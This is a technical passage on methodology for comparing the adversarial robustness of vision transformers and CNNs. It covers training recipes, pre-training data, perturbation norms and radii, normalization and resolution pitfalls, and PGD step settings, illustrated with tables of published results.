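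The published scores support them. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, Bai and colleagues' undefended DeiT-S scored 4.3 points higher than their ResNet-50. In the tables of Shao and colleagues, a DeiT-S trained by its designers' method scores 43.1% at the same budget and a ResNet-50 variant scores 13.2%, a lead of almost 30 points. The two comparisons give very different impressions of the same two families, although the length of training is not the only difference, because the second DeiT-S had also learned to imitate the outputs of another network, a technique called distillation.

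Bai and colleagues used DeiT's 300-epoch recipe elsewhere in their paper, for tests on unusual photographs. DeiT-S then reached 79.9% clean accuracy, against 78.1% for ResNet-50. They called this comparison less interesting and even unfair, since the more accurate model should do better on the other tests too, so they paired DeiT-S with ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 had matched in size, training length and clean accuracy at 100 epochs, but at 300 epochs an evaluator can match only two of the three.

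But taking each model "at its best" raises the question of what it is best at. Designers usually tune for clean accuracy, and that can be a poor guide to robustness. Shao and colleagues tested three versions of essentially the same transformer, ViT-B/16, with AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001:

- The original version, which learned from 14 million additional images, kept 39.8%.
- DeiT-B, which its designers trained with distillation and no additional images, kept 42.7%.
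- A version trained with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly, kept 59.8%.

Training accounts for the whole 20-point spread, apart from any effect of the extra token that DeiT-B uses for distillation. The original version was 18.2 points ahead of the best CNN in the table, so training can move a score about as far as the apparent gap between the families. Choosing by clean accuracy would also have missed the most robust version, which classifies 76.7% of unaltered images correctly. ConvNeXt-S classifies 82.7% of them correctly but keeps only 15.9% under the attack.

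Some notation makes the disagreement precise. Let $R(a, r)$ be the robust accuracy of architecture $a$ after training with recipe $r$. A common-recipe study measures

$$R(\text{ViT}, r) - R(\text{CNN}, r)$$

for one choice of $r$, while a study of models at their best aims at

$$\max_r R(\text{ViT}, r) - \max_r R(\text{CNN}, r)$$

The recipe swaps by Bai and colleagues show that the robustness gap between two networks trained with the same recipe differs from the gap when each uses its best recipe. The two gaps would be equal if every recipe raised or lowered both networks' robustness by the same amount.

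When both models are trained the same way, any difference in robustness must come from the architecture, but another training recipe may reverse it. Comparing each model at its best is closer to what someone choosing a model wants to know. But nobody can search every recipe, so in practice the result also depends on how long each design's developers spent on tuning and whether they tuned for robustness at all.

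Training models with the same recipe can show that architecture affects robustness without showing which part of the architecture is responsible. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) used DeiT's full 300-epoch recipe for nearly all their models so that only the architecture could explain the differences. They tested stylized, corrupted and sketched images, not adversarial ones. ResNet-50 did worse than DeiT-S on all four test sets, which was consistent with Bai and colleagues' earlier conclusion that self-attention was responsible. They then gave CNNs of similar size larger input patches, larger convolutions and fewer activation and normalization layers. These CNNs beat DeiT-S on all four test sets without any self-attention, which showed that the earlier study had credited the wrong component.

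### Pre-training data

Many models train on a larger collection of images before they train on ImageNet. This pre-training should be considered separately from the training recipe, because the same recipe can be used with very different amounts of data. In the study by Shao and colleagues, the original ViTs had first trained on 14 million images, while most of the CNNs had trained only on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million.

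To check whether additional data explained the result, Shao and colleagues included two CNNs pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million additional images. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, these kept 6.5% and 8.1%, less than the 14.3% of ResNet-18 and the 13.2% of the ResNet-50 variant, both trained without additional data. Shao and colleagues conclude that pre-training on clean images does not improve adversarial robustness. The comparison is rather loose, since the two pre-trained CNNs also used a different training method from the others. The DeiT models are stronger evidence. They kept about 43% without any additional images, twice as much as the best CNN, so a larger dataset does not explain their lead.

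Pinto and colleagues match the models' pre-training data but not their training recipes. By default they use models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and they criticize an earlier study for comparing transformers pre-trained on that dataset with CNNs trained from scratch on ImageNet. An evaluator who wants each model at its best can also match the data, because the amount of data is not a property of either architecture.

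Pre-training can also help without extra images. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, started adversarial training from networks already trained to classify ordinary ImageNet images instead of from random weights. This raised robust accuracy by 7.3 points for ViT-S, which is the same size as DeiT-S, and by 4.5 points for ConvNeXt-T. Starting from networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k brought no further benefit. A matched comparison therefore has to give both networks the same kind of starting point as well as the same images.

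### ConvNeXt and ViT under the same recipes

The study by Singh and colleagues is also the most informative comparison of adversarially trained transformers and modern CNNs among those discussed here, because each network went through the same sequence of training recipes. The researchers used AdamW throughout, trained against a two-step variant of PGD at 4/255, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images.

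They chose three networks with 22 to 29 million parameters and 4.3 to 4.6 billion FLOPs. ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T are standard designs. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the layout of a ViT, with the same 16-pixel patches and a stack of identical blocks, but uses convolutions where the ViT uses self-attention. Singh and colleagues also built versions with a convolutional stem, which replaces the single step that cuts the image into patches with a few small convolutional layers. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, and the scores are percentages:

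| Training | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T with conv. stem | ViT-S with conv. stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, simple cropping, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 37.6 | 34.4 |
| Start from a clean model | 41.6 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 44.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 38.5 | 39.2 | 47.5 | 44.0 |
| 300 epochs | 48.6 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

The standard ConvNeXt-T beats the standard ViT-S in every row, by 2.5 to 7.3 points depending on the recipe. Heavy augmentation added 4.9 points to ConvNeXt-T but almost nothing to ViT-S until training was extended. The longer training then added 4.8 points to ViT-S and only 2.1 to ConvNeXt-T. A researcher who could afford only 50 epochs would therefore report a much larger advantage for the CNN than one who could afford 300, even though both had matched the two models' training perfectly.

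Among the versions with a convolutional stem, the transformer is 2.1 points ahead in the second row and behind in the other three. Each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so a lead of that size is suggestive at most. (A ViT with convolutional layers at the front is also no longer a pure transformer.)

Comparing isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ViT-S comes closest to isolating the effect of self-attention, and their scores never differ by more than 0.7 points. Replacing self-attention with convolution seems to make little difference here, and ConvNeXt-T's lead seems to come from other features, such as smaller patches or the way it reduces the image's resolution in stages. This is less clear with the convolutional stem, where the ViT leads the isotropic CNN by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

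One speculative explanation for the near-tie comes from *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*. In its simplified two-layer transformer, moderate-strength attacks during training cancel the updates to the attention weights. Attention then stays almost uniform across patches, and the network behaves like a linear model. If large ViTs behave similarly, self-attention would do little to help them. But the theorem assumes artificial data with a single informative patch per image, so it would take an experiment to find out whether this happens in large ViTs.

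Singh and colleagues also avoided a problem that Bai and colleagues had met. They started from a clean model and could then train both families with heavy augmentation from the first epoch without collapse. When they started from random weights, their ConvNeXt, too, failed to train with heavy augmentation. Some of what looked like an incompatibility between an architecture and a recipe was therefore due to the starting weights. They did not try their recipe on ResNet-50, so their results don't show whether it would still tie with DeiT-S.

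The recipes are not perfectly neutral, because Singh and colleagues took most of their augmentation settings from the paper that introduced ConvNeXt, though they chose a learning rate in the range used for both ConvNeXt and DeiT. They report that varying the weight decay and label smoothing around their defaults had no effect on robustness. The number of steps in the training attack mattered only a little. Going from one step to two raised the robustness of ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem from 46.4% to 47.5%.

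The standard ViT-S ranges from 31.8% to 44.0% in the table, and ConvNeXt-T from 37.1% to 48.6%. Pairing the best ViT-S with the worst ConvNeXt-T would put the transformer almost seven points ahead. This can happen by accident in studies that collect models from different teams. Publishing every combination of architecture and recipe, as Singh and colleagues did, takes more training runs than a single matched comparison, but it lets readers see whether the ranking depends on the recipe.

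Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, the pair most closely matched in size, also tied. They have nearly identical parameter counts and FLOPs, and Singh and colleagues list versions of both that one other research group trained for 300 epochs against three-step attacks. Swin-B kept 56.2% accuracy under attack and ConvNeXt-B kept 55.8%, again on 5,000 images.

### Equal against one kind of attack

Every adversarially trained model so far in this section defended against the kind of attack it had trained on, with a limit on the largest change to any pixel value. Singh and colleagues also tested perturbations with a limit on their Euclidean length and on the sum of all the changes, which the models had not trained against. They included the two networks of Bai and colleagues (the ResNet appears, from its score, to be the GELU version):

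| Limit on the perturbation | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change of 4/255 | 35.5% | 36.6% |
| Euclidean length of 2 | 18.2% | 41.4% |
| Sum of changes of 75 | 3.9% | 21.8% |

The tie thus becomes a gap of 23 points under the Euclidean limit. This does not establish a weakness of CNNs in general. After the full recipe, the standard ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S scored 38.0% and 37.5% under the same limit, and with a convolutional stem they reached 48.4% and 50.4%. Among larger models with such a stem, ViT-B reached 56.3% and ConvNeXt-B 49.1%, even though ConvNeXt-B was 1.5 points more robust to the attack used in training. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

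Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, found a similar split in a broader comparison that matched sizes less carefully. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against PGD at a budget of 8/255, with the same optimizer (AdamW), schedule, augmentation and number of epochs. Their ResNets trained without trouble under AdamW. Sizes ranged from 0.7 to 56 million parameters because equalizing them made training collapse. Under AutoAttack at the training budget, ResNet kept 45.4% accuracy and ViT 38.0%. When the team counted an image as correct only if the model withstood every attack they tried, including those with the two other kinds of limit, ViT kept 29.2% and ResNet 14.3%.

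The same reversal appears in two of the three pairs that Liu and colleagues matched by parameter count. But it is difficult to test transformers fairly on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training under the common recipe, ResNet classified 95.6% of unaltered images correctly and ViT only 86.7%. ViT's lower score at the training budget may therefore reflect the difficulty of learning from 50,000 small images more than a lack of robustness.

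## Setting the perturbation budget

After choosing the models and their training, the evaluator must set the perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker may change each image. A radius such as 4/255 only partly defines this budget, which also depends on the norm (the rule for measuring the size of a change), the scale of the pixel values and the image resolution. Changing any of these can change which model looks more robust.

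Besides the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any value, evaluators use two others. For a perturbation $\delta$ with $d$ values, they are

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A limit on the $L_\infty$ norm lets the attacker change every value in the image slightly. A limit on $L_2$ (Euclidean length) or $L_1$ (the sum of all absolute changes) also permits large changes to a few values. Singh and colleagues use an $L_1$ radius of 75, which would let an attacker turn 75 of an image's 150,528 values from darkest to brightest.

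### Radii that are too large or too small

Bai and colleagues' results for undefended models show how a large radius can hide differences in robustness. Under AutoAttack with an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4/255, which is almost sixteen times as large, both kept 0.0%. The tie at zero is a floor effect, so it does not show that the two models are equally robust. DeiT-S's lead at 0.001 is too large to be sampling noise, and clean accuracy cannot explain it, since the two models were almost equally accurate on unaltered images.

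*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same problem in a study of image size. An undefended ImageNet model's accuracy under the attacks was between 0 and 3.1%, too low to show any trend.

A very small radius avoids the floor, but saving the adversarial example to an image file may erase the perturbation. A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of a gray level, the step of 1/255 between neighbouring brightness values in an 8-bit image. If the original image contains only whole levels, saving the adversarial example as an 8-bit image rounds every value back to its original level. The attack then works only if the attacker can feed fractional values directly to the network.

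A change must reach half a gray level, or about 0.002, to survive rounding. Evaluators can still use smaller radii to compare how sensitive two architectures are to tiny changes, but they learn little about whether someone could fool a deployed classifier with a picture. Testing that requires a radius of at least one gray level and usually adversarially trained models.

### Pixel scale and normalization

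Papers state the radius in different units. Bai and colleagues label one of their tables "ε = 4", meaning 4/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) write "ε = 0.3" to mean 0.3/255. A reader who took that as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 would overestimate the budget by a factor of 255.

A subtler error can occur in the evaluation code. Most classifiers normalize an image before processing it. For each colour channel $c$, they subtract a mean $\mu_c$ and divide by a standard deviation $\sigma_c$:

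$$z_c = \frac{x_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

A change of $\epsilon$ in the normalized value $z_c$ is a change of $\sigma_c\epsilon$ in the pixel value $x_c$. If the evaluator applies the same $\epsilon$ after normalization, models that normalize their inputs with different standard deviations $\sigma_c$ receive different pixel budgets.

The usual constants for ResNet-50 in timm, a widely used library of image models, are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue. The original ViT models in the library use 0.5 for all three. The ratios are

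$$\frac{0.5}{0.229} \approx 2.18, \qquad \frac{0.5}{0.224} \approx 2.23, \qquad \frac{0.5}{0.225} \approx 2.22$$

The perturbation limit would thus be about 2.2 times as large for the ViT as for the ResNet. At a nominal radius of 4/255, each pixel value could change by 2 gray levels for the ViT but only about 0.9 for the ResNet. DeiT normally uses the same normalization constants as ResNet, so the error would also make DeiT look more robust than ViT. Constants can differ even between versions of one architecture, so the evaluator should read them from each model's configuration.

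Evaluators can avoid confusion over units by making normalization the first layer of the model, so that the attack operates on pixel values from 0 to 1. They can then compare each attacked image with the original and check that no pixel value changed by more than $\epsilon$. A paper can still use normalized units if it gives the conversion. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, report the strength of adversarial training in normalized units and tell readers to multiply by 0.2 to convert it.

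### Image resolution

Some vision transformers take images of 384 by 384 pixels instead of 224 by 224. An $L_\infty$ radius of $\epsilon$ allows every value to change by $\epsilon$, so the largest permitted $L_2$ change is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. At 4/255, that gives

- $(4/255)\sqrt{224 \times 224 \times 3} \approx 6.1$ at the lower resolution
- $(4/255)\sqrt{384 \times 384 \times 3} \approx 10.4$ at the higher one.

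Keeping the $L_2$ radius fixed has the opposite effect on each pixel. An $L_2$ change of 2, spread evenly, moves each value by 1.3 gray levels at 224 pixels but by only 0.8 at 384. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose scaling the radius with the number of values,

$$\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$$

where $p$ is 1 or 2 for the $L_1$ or $L_2$ norm. This keeps the typical change per pixel constant.

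Even with this correction, theory predicts that larger inputs make a network more vulnerable. For a small $L_\infty$ attack, the loss rises by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

which is the radius times the sum of the absolute gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model has the same form, and with a fixed average weight the effect grows in proportion to $d$. But the standard way of initializing a network makes the weights smaller as the number of inputs grows, by a factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Adding up $d$ such terms gives a total proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. Going from 224 to 384 pixels would then make the same $L_\infty$ attack about 1.7 times as damaging.

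Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of fully connected and convolutional networks at initialization. Their theorems do not cover self-attention or the residual connections used in both ResNets and ViTs.

The researchers tested whether the effect persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels wide to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained CNNs with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the gradients still grew with $\sqrt{d}$ and the larger inputs were more vulnerable. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence and eventually removed it, though clean accuracy began to fall at about that point. Differences in input size therefore distort comparisons between undefended models more than comparisons between adversarially trained ones.

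Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds values but no information, whereas real high-resolution images also contain more detail. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) reports that ResNet-18 models distinguishing dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels were more vulnerable at higher resolution.

The broadest test is in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026). They trained 192 networks on three image datasets, each shrunk to widths between 64 and 400 pixels, and looked for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. They measured perturbations by mean squared change per value and concluded that attacks become easier as resolution rises.

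The effect of image size on measured robustness depends on the unit of the perturbation. To fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 90% of photographs of vegetable seeds, an attacker needed a root-mean-square change of up to 4.0 gray levels at 64 × 64 pixels and 1.7 at 400 × 400. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, these changes have total $L_2$ lengths of 1.7 and 4.6. The model was therefore easier to fool on the larger images for a given change per pixel, but harder to fool for a given total length.

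The cause is also unsettled. According to one line of theory, high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples inevitable if each class spreads smoothly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a tiny and shrinking share of that space, so the theory guarantees nothing about their images. The network's input size can't be the whole explanation either. One of their models, based on a pre-trained vision transformer, resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, but the per-pixel change needed to fool it on the seed photographs still fell by about two thirds as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels.

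Higher resolution can even improve measured robustness. Singh and colleagues took models that they had adversarially trained at 224 pixels and tested them on larger versions of the images. Their ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem gave these accuracies, in percent:

| $L_\infty$ radius | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
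| 4/255 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 8/255 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

Models recognize larger images better, and at a perturbation budget of 4/255 this outweighs the additional freedom that larger images give the attacker. But at 8/255, the advantage is gone by 288 pixels. When Singh and colleagues raised the $L_2$ radius in proportion to the image width, $L_2$ robustness improved only marginally.

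An attack's effectiveness also depends on whether it changes the image before or after resizing. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes attacks on a ViT that detects images from unfamiliar classes. The ViT received 32-pixel images enlarged to 224 or 384 pixels. Attacks on the small originals were less effective than attacks on the enlarged versions, where every new pixel could change independently. When comparing architectures, the simplest solution is to use the same input resolution for both models and attack at that resolution. If a model needs a larger input, the evaluator can attack the same original image for every model before resizing it, and compute gradients through the resizing step.

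### How the norm can change the winner

The CIFAR-10 study by Liu and colleagues contains the clearest reversals. All 20 of its architectures trained against $L_\infty$ attacks. The $L_\infty$ scores below come from AutoAttack and the others from PGD, all in percent:

| Network | Kind | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | $L_2$, 1.5 | $L_1$, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CNN | 45.4 | 17.5 | 15.9 |
| VGG | CNN | 41.7 | 26.8 | 31.5 |
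| Swin | transformer | 41.3 | 26.6 | 30.5 |
| PVTv2 | transformer | 38.2 | 35.8 | 46.1 |
| ViT | transformer | 38.0 | 30.9 | 39.3 |
| CvT | transformer with convolutions | 33.7 | 12.8 | 9.3 |

CNNs have the four highest $L_\infty$ scores in the study but none of the five highest $L_1$ or $L_2$ scores. PVTv2, a transformer that reduces the image's resolution in stages, trails ResNet by 7 points under $L_\infty$ but leads it by 30 under $L_1$. PGD probably overstates some of the $L_1$ and $L_2$ scores. Under $L_\infty$, where results from both attacks are available, it overstated ResNet's score by at least 8.8 points and ViT's by at least 8.0. If the $L_1$ errors are about as large and as similar between models, they would not reverse PVTv2's 30-point lead.

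But some networks' scores do not follow the division between CNNs and transformers. VGG, a CNN, scores almost the same as Swin under all three norms, while CvT does worse than ResNet under all three. Patch size may explain much of the pattern. When Liu and colleagues reduced PVTv2's patches from four pixels wide to one, its $L_\infty$ score rose from 38.2% to 46.6%, slightly above ResNet's, and its $L_1$ score fell from 46.1% to 24.8%. The change moved its results most of the way towards ResNet's, even though the network still used self-attention.

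A small change at the front of a CNN can also affect robustness unevenly across norms. Under Singh and colleagues' shortest training recipe, adding a convolutional stem to ConvNeXt-T barely changed its $L_\infty$ score but raised its $L_2$ score from 28.9% to 40.2% and its $L_1$ score from 8.8% to 18.6%.

The reversal may also be weaker on larger datasets. When Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison on ImageNet, ViT classified 24.8% of images correctly under every attack and ResNet 20.1%. That gap is less than 5 points, compared with 15 on CIFAR-10.

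Readers need to know the radius as well as the norm to compare robustness scores. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, Liu and colleagues use an $L_2$ radius of 8 and an $L_1$ radius of 1,600, whereas Singh and colleagues use 2 and 75. The two papers therefore measure "$L_1$ robustness" under budgets that differ by a factor of about 21.

A weak attack can also make the ranking of models appear to change. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, attacked undefended models either by changing pixels directly or by changing the phase of the image's Fourier transform, which shifts the wave patterns that make up the image. At high success rates, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to the pixel attack but more vulnerable to the phase attack. However, the phase attack also changes the pixels, so an ideal pixel attack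 would do at least as well at the same $L_2$ length. The study's pixel attack therefore probably missed adversarial examples for the transformers and overstated their robustness.

### Accuracy curves and the smallest successful perturbation

Which model is more robust can depend on the radius, so evaluators should measure accuracy at several radii and plot a curve for each model. Benz and colleagues ran PGD-20 on undefended models at several radii and reported how often each model misclassified the attacked images. Subtracting those rates from 100% gives the accuracies below for ResNet-50 and for a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet. The last two columns show the share of initially correct images that remain correct, which is each accuracy divided by the model's clean accuracy.

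| $L_\infty$ radius (gray levels) | ViT-L/16 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-L/16 share | ResNet-50 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.2% | 93.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 55.1% | 64.2% | 70% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 13.7% | 29% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 9.4% | 2.1% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1% | 0% |

The accuracy curves cross between 0.1 and 0.3 gray levels. Benz and colleagues observe that transformers can look less robust than CNNs when the perturbation is very small. Here, clean accuracy accounts for the ResNet's lead at 0.1, since the two models lose almost the same share of the images that they initially classified correctly. From 0.3 onwards, the ViT keeps a larger share. (The ViT is also about twelve times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the architecture.)

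When two models' accuracy curves cross, neither model is more robust at every radius. Someone choosing a classifier should compare the accuracies at the largest change they expect an attacker to make, and fix that radius before seeing the results. Someone comparing architectures should report the crossing and check whether it remains after dividing each model's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy. Near the crossing, the difference in accuracy may be smaller than the sampling noise.

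Differences in training can make robustness curves cross even when the architecture stays the same. Kim and colleagues compared a ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with one trained only on ImageNet. The pre-trained model was more robust to perturbations above a root-mean-square change of about 1.4 gray levels, and less robust below it.

Instead of choosing radii in advance, the evaluator can search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. Let $r(x)$ be its size, with $r(x) = 0$ if the model already misclassifies the image. The accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ is the share of images with $r(x) > \epsilon$, so one set of these values yields the entire curve. The area under the curve is their mean:

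$$\int_0^\infty A(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \text{mean of } r(x)$$

A single average doesn't show whether two models' accuracy curves cross. Linear interpolation between the measured accuracies of ViT-L/16 and ResNet-50 gives a median perturbation needed to cause an error of about 0.13 gray levels for the ViT and 0.16 for the ResNet. The means are in the opposite order, at roughly 0.25 and 0.18. The ResNet resists slightly larger changes on a typical image, but the ViT has more images that are unusually hard to attack.

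The smallest perturbation an attack finds is also only an upper bound on the true minimum. Benz and colleagues used two attacks that search for short $L_2$ perturbations, C&W and DeepFool. For a ResNet-50 pre-trained on a large collection of tagged images, the average length was 0.380 with C&W and 0.149 with DeepFool. For the ViT-L/16 in the table, it was 0.335 and 0.261. The ResNet looks more robust under C&W, but the ViT looks more robust under DeepFool. An evaluator should therefore run several attacks and keep the shortest successful perturbation for each image.

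## Setting the step count and the step size

The perturbation budget limits how far each pixel value may move, but the step count $T$ and the step size $\alpha$ determine whether PGD can move it that far. Papers usually include only the step count in the name of the attack, as in "PGD-40", but a higher count does not necessarily mean a stronger attack, because forty small steps can cover less distance than ten larger ones.

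### How far a pixel can travel

Each PGD step moves a pixel value up or down by $\alpha$, so after $T$ steps it can be at most $T\alpha$ from where it started. Dividing by the budget gives a travel ratio:

$$\text{travel ratio} = \frac{T\alpha}{\epsilon}$$

An attack that starts from the clean image can use the whole perturbation budget only if the step count times the step size is at least as large as the budget. An attack that starts from a random point needs this product to be twice the budget, because a pixel may begin at one limit and have to cross to the other.

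Bhojanapalli and colleagues set the budget to one gray level and ran PGD for eight steps of 1/8 gray level, so the ratio of total step length to budget is 1. They describe no random start, so each pixel begins at its clean value and reaches the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at all eight steps. If $k$ of the steps go in the opposite direction, the pixel ends $|8 - 2k|/8$ gray levels from its clean value. This distance is 0.75 for one opposite step and 0.5 for two.

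Falling short of the limit weakens the attack when the first gradient was misleading, but does no harm if the loss is highest somewhere inside the permitted range. Suppose a pixel moves down at the first step and up, towards the limit, at the next seven. It ends at only 0.75 gray levels. With steps of 1/4 gray level, it would have reached the limit by the sixth step.

Shao and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps and otherwise kept the default settings of Foolbox, a software library of adversarial attacks. Foolbox's documentation gives a default step size of 1/30 of the budget and a random start, and an older release has the same defaults. The fraction appears in the documentation as 0.01/0.3. A budget of 0.3 is customary for MNIST's handwritten digits, so the default step size probably comes from experiments on digits rather than photographs.

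| Attack | Steps | Step size ÷ budget | Start | Travel ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | Clean image | 1 |
| PGD of Bhojanapalli and colleagues | 8 | 1/8 | Clean image | 1 |
| Foolbox PGD, default | 40 | 1/30 | Random | 1.33 |
| Foolbox Basic Iterative Method, default | 10 | 1/5 | Clean image | 2 |

The Basic Iterative Method uses the same update as PGD but starts from the original image instead of a random point near it. At the default settings, its ten steps can move a pixel farther in total than PGD's forty. Its pixels also need to move less to reach the edge of the allowed range, because they start at the center, while PGD's random start can place a pixel near the opposite edge.

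At a ratio of 1.33, a third of pixels run out of steps before reaching the limit they are moving toward, assuming that the random starting values are spread evenly between the two limits and that each pixel's gradient never changes sign. The other two thirds start within 1.33 budgets of that limit and reach it. On average, pixels end at 8/9 of the budget in the harmful direction, so if the loss were linear, the attack would achieve about 89% of the possible increase in loss. Gradients that change sign would reduce this further.

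The short total distance that the steps could cover may therefore have made Shao and colleagues' PGD-40 a little weaker than one would expect from 40 steps. This is probably not the main reason Swin-S's accuracy fell by another 32 points under AutoAttack, because they used the same settings for all the models and VGG16's accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

### One step or eight

Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet validation images with both FGSM and their eight-step PGD, at the same budget of one gray level. They converted the budget to each model's own normalization, which avoids the error in units described in the previous section. For the models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, these are the accuracies under attack, in percent:

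| Pair | FGSM: ViT | FGSM: ResNet | PGD: ViT | PGD: ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101×1 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50×3 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 15.9 | 13.0 |
| ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101×3 | 40.5 | 44.4 | 16.2 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/32 and ResNet-152×4 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 24.7 | 13.9 |

The ResNet does better in all four pairs under FGSM. Under PGD, the ViT does better in three, and the models in the fourth differ by two images in 1,000. Each score has a sampling error of 1 to 1.6 points, so of the ViT's three leads under PGD (1.8, 2.9 and 10.8 points), only the largest is convincing on its own.

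The direction of the change is more reliable than any single reversal. The full results contain twelve pairs of a ViT and a ResNet, four for each of three pre-training datasets. Going from FGSM to PGD improves the ViT's position relative to the ResNet in eleven of them. In the exception, the ResNet had already fallen to 2.0% under FGSM and could not fall much further.

Switching from FGSM to PGD does not always change which network is more robust. After pre-training on 300 million images, the ResNets lead by 5.6 to 14.3 points under FGSM. Under PGD their largest lead is 3.9 points, and in one pair the ViT is slightly ahead. Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude only that the two kinds of network are equally vulnerable to PGD.

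They attribute the change to the patch embedding. Write $u$ for the pixel values of one patch and $e = Wu$ for its embedding, leaving out constant terms. The gradient for the patch is then

$$\nabla_u L = W^\top \nabla_e L$$

All 768 values of a 16×16-pixel patch therefore get their gradients from the same vector, $\nabla_e L$, through one matrix. In a ResNet, the gradients of distant pixels come from different, smaller windows. This could make a single step more damaging to a ViT than to a ResNet, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest.

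Their pictures of the PGD perturbations fit this account. The ViT patterns line up with the patch borders, while the ResNet patterns are less coherent. This shows that patches shape the perturbation, but not that they make a single step more effective.

If wide patches make the first gradient unusually effective, a ViT with 32-pixel patches should lose less from the additional steps than one with 16-pixel patches. It does in all six comparisons between ViTs with the same label and pre-training, but the difference is 1.3 points or less in three of them, so the scores support the explanation only weakly.

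The step size may also have contributed. FGSM moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the limit, whereas PGD with a travel ratio of 1 leaves a pixel short of it whenever the pixel's gradient changes sign between steps. If gradients change sign more often in ViTs, the eight-step attack was weaker against them and overstated their robustness. Repeating the attack with larger steps would test this.

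### When more steps stop helping

Bai and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained models at 4/255 with increasing numbers of PGD steps and then with AutoAttack. The last row subtracts the score of the ReLU ResNet-50 from that of DeiT-S:

| Model | PGD-5 | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 38.70% | 34.19% | 32.47% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
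| ResNet-50 with GELU | 44.01% | 40.98% | 40.28% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | 43.95% | 41.03% | 40.34% | 40.32% | 35.50% |
| DeiT-S minus ReLU ResNet-50 | 5.3 points | 6.8 points | 7.9 points | 8.1 points | 9.1 points |

DeiT-S is more robust than the ReLU ResNet under every attack tested, but its lead grows from 5.3 points with PGD-5 to 9.1 points with AutoAttack, the stronger attack. Five steps overstated the robustness of both models, especially the ResNet's. Using only PGD-5 would therefore have understated the gap between them by more than two fifths.

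By contrast, the GELU ResNet and DeiT-S stay within 0.1 points of each other under all five attacks. The need for more steps here seems to depend more on the activation function than on convolution or self-attention. ReLU's abrupt gradient changes may slow the attack's progress, though the experiment did not test this.

The curves are almost flat by 50 steps. Doubling the count to 100 lowers the scores by 0.21 percentage points for the ReLU ResNet, 0.01 for the GELU ResNet and 0.02 for DeiT-S, or about 105, 5 and 10 more failures in a test of 50,000 images. Such small drops could mean that the attack has found nearly all the failures there are to find.

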